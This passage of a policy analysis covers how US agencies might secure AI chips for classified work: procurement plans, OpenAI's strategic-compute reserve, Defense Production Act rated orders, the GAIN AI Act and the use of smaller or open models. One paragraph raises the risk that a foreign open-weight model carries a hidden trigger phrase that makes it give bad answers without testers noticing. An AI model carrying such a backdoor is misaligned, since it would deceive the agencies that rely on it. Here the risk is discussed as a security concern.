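| Buy all 3,000 at once | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Buy 1,000 a year | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 8.8 |

The figures measure computing power, with 1.0 equal to 1,000 of the first year's chips. The two plans deliver almost the same amount over three years, but the second leaves the agency with 70% more computing power at the end and some of the latest chips. Newer chips usually cost more, so the real advantage would be smaller. The second plan also gives the agency only a third as much computing power in the first year as under the first plan, when its analysts are already short of it. Agencies could follow the second plan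 without asking for money again each year, because Congress usually gives them three years to commit procurement money.

Agencies can be less cautious about spending on buildings than on chips, because racks of different generations can use the same power lines and much of the same cooling equipment. Newer racks tend to draw more electricity, but an agency that builds a hall with power to spare can replace the racks later without repeating all the construction and most of the accreditation. There is a good case for paying for the hall first, even before anyone knows which chips will go inside, since it takes longest to build and goes out of date most slowly.

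Leasing moves some of the risk to a supplier. A cloud company would buy the racks and lease them to an agency for perhaps three years, after which the agency could lease newer ones. The company would want a price that covers the risk of being left with old racks, which may be hard to reuse elsewhere because officials must first be sure that no secret data remains on them. Depending on the terms, federal budget rules may also require the agency to have the money for the full lease when it signs, or at least enough for the first year and the cost of cancelling. The agency may therefore still have to ask Congress for a large sum at the start.

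Renting by the hour gives an agency the most freedom to change chips, and it suits work that comes in bursts. Agencies generally pay for recurring services like this from operating accounts, which the Iran war had drained, so more computing could mean fewer flight hours. Hourly rental also works only if someone has already installed more racks than the regular users need. A cloud company can't offer spare Top Secret racks to commercial customers, so it will probably ask for a minimum payment before it builds, which makes the arrangement much like a lease. The lack of spare capacity is one argument for the standing supply that OpenAI has proposed.

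## Proposals to give government a guaranteed share

Extra money lets an agency order chips but doesn't get them delivered sooner. Some proposals would go further by having the government keep machines in reserve, require suppliers to fill its orders first, or give American buyers first refusal on chips that would otherwise go to certain foreign countries. Agencies could also reduce the number of Grace Blackwells they need.

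| Proposal | Who would act | Power they would use | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic compute | Congress and the administration | New spending | Machines, buildings and staff ready in advance |
| Rated orders | Defence, energy and commerce officials | Defense Production Act | Suppliers fill government orders first |
| First refusal for Americans | Commerce Department | Export licences, under a new law | Some foreign buyers wait longer |
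| Flexible hardware, open or smaller models | The agencies | Ordinary contracts | Less need for the scarcest chips |

### OpenAI's proposal for strategic compute

In his letter of 26 May 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged congressional leaders to secure "strategic compute", a "dedicated, ready supply" of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff for running the most advanced models. He argued that models improve within months but new hardware takes much longer to install, so defenders may still be preparing for one jump in ability when the next arrives. He cited Los Alamos as an example of good preparation, because it already had the Venado supercomputer and could run OpenAI's o3 model on it.

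Lehane wanted the capacity to be "refreshable" and under government control, and he thought a one-time funding request would not be enough. But he didn't propose a sum, choose an agency to run the programme or say whether the government should own the machines. Congress would probably have to approve money every year, so late budgets could still cause trouble. They would cause less than they do now, because stopgap funding usually covers existing programmes.

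Lehane compared the idea to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which Congress created in 1975 after an Arab oil embargo. The government stores crude oil there and releases some when supplies fail. He acknowledged "distinctions" between the two but didn't list them.

The comparison with an oil reserve works for timing, because a secure data centre also has to be prepared before a crisis. It works badly for the chips, which lose their value much faster than oil. Oil keeps for decades, but if performance per chip continues to rise 1.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI has found, a three-year-old accelerator does about a quarter of the work of a new one. Unused computing time is also lost, whereas unused oil remains available. And a stored chip is useful only for models that someone has prepared to run on it.

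Keeping such a reserve up to date would therefore be a permanent expense. If the government spent the $9 billion it has requested on a reserve, $5.3 billion to $6.3 billion would go to Nvidia, based on Jensen Huang's estimates that the company receives 58% to 70% of the cost of a data centre. Replacing that hardware every four years would cost $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year, before electricity and staff.

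The oil comparison suits secure data-center halls better than chips. The government could keep some halls powered but partly empty, then install the latest racks when it needed them. This would be cheaper than storing chips, but useful only if the racks arrived quickly.

An idle reserve also wastes computing time that could be sold. At the low estimate, $9 billion would buy 72,000 accelerators. If they were idle half the time, the unused hours would be worth about $1.6 billion a year at the commercial rental price of March 2026. The government could rent out the spare capacity or give it to researchers. Lehane didn't suggest this, but *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) had already proposed a publicly owned cloud, partly to support research. There would be no lack of users, since scientists from around the world compete for time on Frontier, an Energy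 Department supercomputer, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*.

Secrecy makes sharing harder, because a university researcher can't log in to a Top Secret machine. It would be easier to start with racks in an accredited hall, which the government could leave on an unclassified network for researchers and paying customers and transfer to a classified network in an emergency. Customers' contracts would have to let the government take the machines back at short notice. Cloud companies already sell interruptible capacity like this at a discount.

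But analysts couldn't use those racks for everyday secret work, which is what the spy agencies reportedly wanted them for in May. Renting is a good way to limit the cost of spare capacity for a crisis, but it does little to supply the machines that agencies need all the time.

### What OpenAI would gain

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal. In a January letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or roughly $175 billion a year, and expected revenue of $30 billion in 2026. She calculated that OpenAI would fall $300 billion short of its commitments even if its revenue rose to $200 billion a year by 2029.

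The company had asked for public support before. In March 2025 it recommended tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure. In October it asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. The October letter, also from Lehane, proposed a strategic reserve of the raw materials for AI systems, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. In November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" loans for chips. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and White House officials indicated that they weren't considering a backstop.

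Strategic compute differs from a loan guarantee because the government would get working machines for its money. It would not rescue OpenAI, since the whole $9 billion is about 5% of OpenAI's spending commitments for one year, and much of it would go to Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI would benefit more from a long-term customer whose hardware suited its models. If the government filled its reserve with Grace Blackwells, OpenAI would have less reason to adapt its models to other hardware, and the agencies would find it harder to leave OpenAI. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring open competition and paying only for machines that can run models from at least two developers.

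### Rated orders under the Defense Production Act

The government can already move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue under the *Defense Production Act of 1950*. An authorized official can put a priority rating on a purchase, and the supplier must then fill that order before its unrated ones.

The Defense Logistics Agency's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS) Fact Sheet* (2026) sets out the rules for rated orders. The purchase must support an approved national defence programme. Most ratings are DO. A DX rating, for programmes of the highest urgency, requires the defence secretary's approval and takes precedence over DO. A company that normally sells the product and can meet the delivery date must accept the order. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. If it can't meet the date even after delaying other customers' orders, it must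 reject the order and offer a new date.

Ratings are a routine part of military buying. The Defense Logistics Agency alone manages more than 300,000 rated orders, for everything from fuel to spare parts. Suppliers must comply even if they then fail to meet commitments to customers who ordered earlier, according to the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026).

Officials can also make an "allocation", which controls how a product is distributed in the domestic market. For example, they could require Nvidia to set aside 3% of its American deliveries for classified networks. An allocation is the closest thing in existing law to a guaranteed share. But the Energy Department treats any request for one as extraordinary and involves its senior leaders in it, so a rated order is more realistic.

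The government has used the act to get accelerators. When Oak Ridge was building Frontier during the pandemic, the act and early ordering let the team speed up most of its orders for AMD processors and GPUs. But in May 2021 the manufacturer told the team it could not find 150 other parts. Many were cheap items such as bolts, gaskets and voltage regulators. Ten people searched for them full-time, and the last cabinet arrived in October, about three months late.

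Frontier is a useful precedent, but it is unclear how much of the speed came from the act and how much from ordering early. The spy agencies have not said whether they put ratings on their orders for Grace Blackwells.

A rated order for Blackwells would reach only part of the supply chain. An agency could place one with Amazon, which would have to pass the rating on to Nvidia. Nvidia would then have to pass it on to its own suppliers, but only those in the United States. The duty might cover TSMC's factory in Arizona and Micron's American plants, but it would not cover TSMC's factories in Taiwan or the Korean companies that make most high-bandwidth memory. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) described the move of advanced chipmaking to companies such as TSMC as a possible security problem for government computing.

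This limit matters less if the government wants only a small number of chips, because Nvidia can divert some that TSMC has already made. The administration was trying to move $800 million from other programmes. At Huang's proportions, about $500 million of that would go to Nvidia, roughly 1% of what buyers spent on GB200 and GB300 chips in the last quarter of 2025. With a rated order, an agency that had a finished hall might have working racks in about three months, instead of nearly six plus its time in the queue.

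If China blockaded Taiwan, a rating would be much less useful. The government could take a larger share of the chips already in the United States, but it could not order a factory in Taiwan to ship more.

A rating also doesn't provide funding, security clearances for engineers or approval for a SCIF. It could speed up some construction, because officials can also rate orders for transformers and cooling equipment. The Trump administration has been preparing to use the act more widely for energy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* describes a March 2026 order that gave the Energy Department more direct authority over energy contracts, followed in April by presidential decisions covering the electricity grid and other infrastructure.

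Poor administration could be another obstacle. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* describes a system that lacks expertise and in which FEMA, the federal disaster agency, still coordinates the act's programmes across government. A team that knows little about AI hardware might give priority ratings to orders for racks but forget the pumps, which would repeat Frontier's problem.

### Putting American buyers first

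The GAIN AI Act would have used export licences to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Under the Senate's version, a company that wanted to sell these chips to a "country of concern" would have had to certify that it had first offered them to American buyers through a public notice. About two dozen countries, including China, are in this category, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*, the seller would also have had to confirm that it had no backlog of American orders. The article describes the rule as covering allies too, perhaps because it is about an earlier draft.

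Supporters of the bill argued that Americans should not have to wait behind Chinese technology companies. According to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*, they were especially concerned about small businesses, start-ups and universities. MacKenzie, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, presented the bill as a response to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China again.

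Nvidia replied in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the rule would apply even to older chips Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. American companies have little use for these chips, so offering them at home first might only delay sales abroad.

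Nvidia's reply looks weaker since March 2026, when the company switched factory capacity from H200s for China to Rubin. The switch shows that chips for China and chips for Americans can compete for the same capacity. The reply is stronger if it means that foreign sales were not the main reason Americans were waiting, since the US government already kept Blackwells out of China.

The bill would have done little for the CIA or the NSA. It protected "United States persons", so Microsoft and Meta would have had the same right to chips as a contractor buying for either agency. It would mainly have freed up H200s, which the agencies could use only if a developer supported those chips. Microsoft backed the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*.

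The White House opposed it as well. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had urged senators to drop the measure. Its backers included the Republicans Jim Banks and Roger Wicker and the Democrat Jack Reed. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the defence authorisation bill for 2026, but the House version did not include it. By December, congressional leaders had reportedly set it aside after Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Shilov's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*.

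Congress turned to a stricter kind of rule in July 2026, when lawmakers added the AI Overwatch Act, another of Banks's bills, to the 2027 defence bill. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by September the two companies were asking the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions. They seem to have failed, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

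A ban is simpler than a first-refusal rule because nobody has to run an auction or check for a backlog. But it gives American agencies no special claim on the chips, and it frees up few Blackwells because Nvidia was already barred from selling them to China. In early December, it was still unclear whether the final defence bill would also include a first-refusal rule.

### Needing fewer scarce chips

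Agencies may be able to do more through their own contracts. An agency could require a developer to deliver each new model within 60 days of its commercial release, in a form that runs on the chips already installed on the agency's classified network. The model would have to run at an agreed speed for an agreed number of users. This would avoid waiting for racks and building a new hall.

The developer would charge for the extra work. As a hypothetical example, if adapting one model took 30 engineers six months, at $1 million a year per engineer, it would cost $15 million. Six new models a year would cost $90 million, or 1% of the $9 billion request. A 60-day deadline would require a larger team, but the real cost would have to be many times higher before new racks became the cheaper way to serve a few hundred analysts. For tens of thousands of users, the older chips would be too slow and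 the agency would need new ones anyway.

A developer might refuse, because the agencies are small customers and its best engineers may be worth more to it working on commercial products. Several agencies asking for the same thing would have more influence than one, especially if a competing developer had already agreed.

Buying from several developers, as President Trump's June memorandum requires, doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, former NSA data scientist Vinh Nguyen describes bringing in rival companies quickly as a way to stop any one of them from becoming a choke point. But if all their models need Grace Blackwells, the government still depends on Nvidia.

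Parts of the government already buy chips from suppliers other than Nvidia. MeriTalk reported that Oak Ridge planned to install Lux, an AI system with AMD's MI355X accelerators, in early 2026. The Department of Energy has announced that Oak Ridge's next supercomputer, Discovery, is due in 2028 and will use AMD's MI430X. But AMD needs the same kinds of memory and packaging as Nvidia, so switching suppliers helps an agency more than it helps the overall market.

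Open-weight models give an agency more control. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government that holds a model's weights doesn't depend on a vendor's policies, finances or cleared staff. This is a good argument, and the sudden loss of Mythos 5 in June strengthened it. The agency could also adapt the model to its older chips itself, or pay a contractor to do it, without waiting for the developer.

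Grogan's claim that open models have reached frontier performance is too strong, since Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models in July's simulated attack. An agency using an open model would have one that nobody could take away, but it would be noticeably worse at some of the agency's most important work. Most of the best open models are also Chinese. An isolated network would stop such a model from sending secrets out, but its developer could have trained it to give bad answers when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and testers might never find that phrase.

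Smaller models can take over routine work such as translation and sorting. If routine requests use 80% of an agency's computing, and a small model can handle them with a tenth of the computing power, the agency's total need falls to 28% of what it was (20% for the hard requests, plus a tenth of 80%). But if AI agents working on hard problems use 80% of the computing, the same change reduces the total only to 82%. Agencies would have to measure their own use to know which case applies. They would also have to accept some mistakes, since a small model that sorts intercepted messages may discard an important one that a better model would have noticed.

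### Objections to giving the government priority

Accelerators that the government takes are unavailable to other buyers. The $9 billion request would have a small effect on the whole market, because the 1,000 to 1,560 racks it might buy are 2% to 3% of the Blackwell racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The effect on particular customers could be larger, because a rated order leaves the supplier to decide who waits. Nvidia has a strong reason to protect the few companies that provide half of its data-centre revenue, so start-ups and universities, whom supporters of the GAIN AI Act wanted to help, might wait instead. Officials could soften the effect on other customers by spreading deliveries over several quarters.

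Public money would also strengthen a few companies that are already very large. Warren accuses OpenAI of preparing to keep its profits while taxpayers cover its losses. Her criticism fits loan guarantees best, because taxpayers would bear any losses without owning anything. It also partly applies to strategic compute, if the government signed long contracts at high prices and rental prices then fell. Under Dodge's proposal for a publicly owned cloud, the government would own the machines but would still have to buy them, most likely from Nvidia. Of these proposals, only requirements for flexible hardware would reduce the suppliers' power.

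The surveillance objection is harder to answer. A shortage of computing power limits how many intercepted messages a model can read, and a guaranteed supply would remove that limit. Trump's memorandum replaced a Biden-era one whose accompanying framework banned some uses, required extra checks on high-impact ones and set minimum standards for managing risk. EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no equivalent. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy itself and approves of its emphasis on human responsibility, but he questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry it out.

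A lack of chips is a poor safeguard against domestic spying, though, because it limits the search for flaws in the government's own networks just as much, and it ends when the racks arrive. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the defence and intelligence bills, along with accountability rules and funding for computing and independent testing. Putting the funding and the limits in the same law makes sense, because Congress has the most influence over how agencies use the machines before it has paid for them.

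### The case for guaranteed access

The best argument for priority is that a government that cannot run frontier models cannot defend against them or assess them. On defence, Lehane writes that OpenAI's models became much more capable, from one generation to the next, of both threatening critical infrastructure and helping to protect it. Defenders therefore need the strongest models and somewhere secure to run them. OpenAI sells such models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but NSA officials reached a similar one when they argued for keeping Mythos, a competitor's model.

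Much cyber defence can be done on ordinary commercial machines. For example, a power company or civilian agency can use a model to check its software without a Top Secret data centre. Secure hardware is most needed when the systems being tested are classified.

Nguyen argues that the government must be able to check what AI companies tell it, because it did not build their models and cannot easily do without them. He writes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and those means include computing power and skilled people.

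A reserve on a much smaller scale than the oil caverns would satisfy both arguments. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K3, one GB300 rack could run about 220 rounds of hacking tests in 30 days, at 10 billion tokens per round. A few racks on each of the main classified networks, replaced with each new generation of chips, would let the government test new models and look for flaws in its most secret systems. It could get that many through rated orders with little harm to anyone else. The case for a thousand racks or more depends on how much everyday intelligence work the agencies would give to AI, and they have not published the figures needed to judge it.
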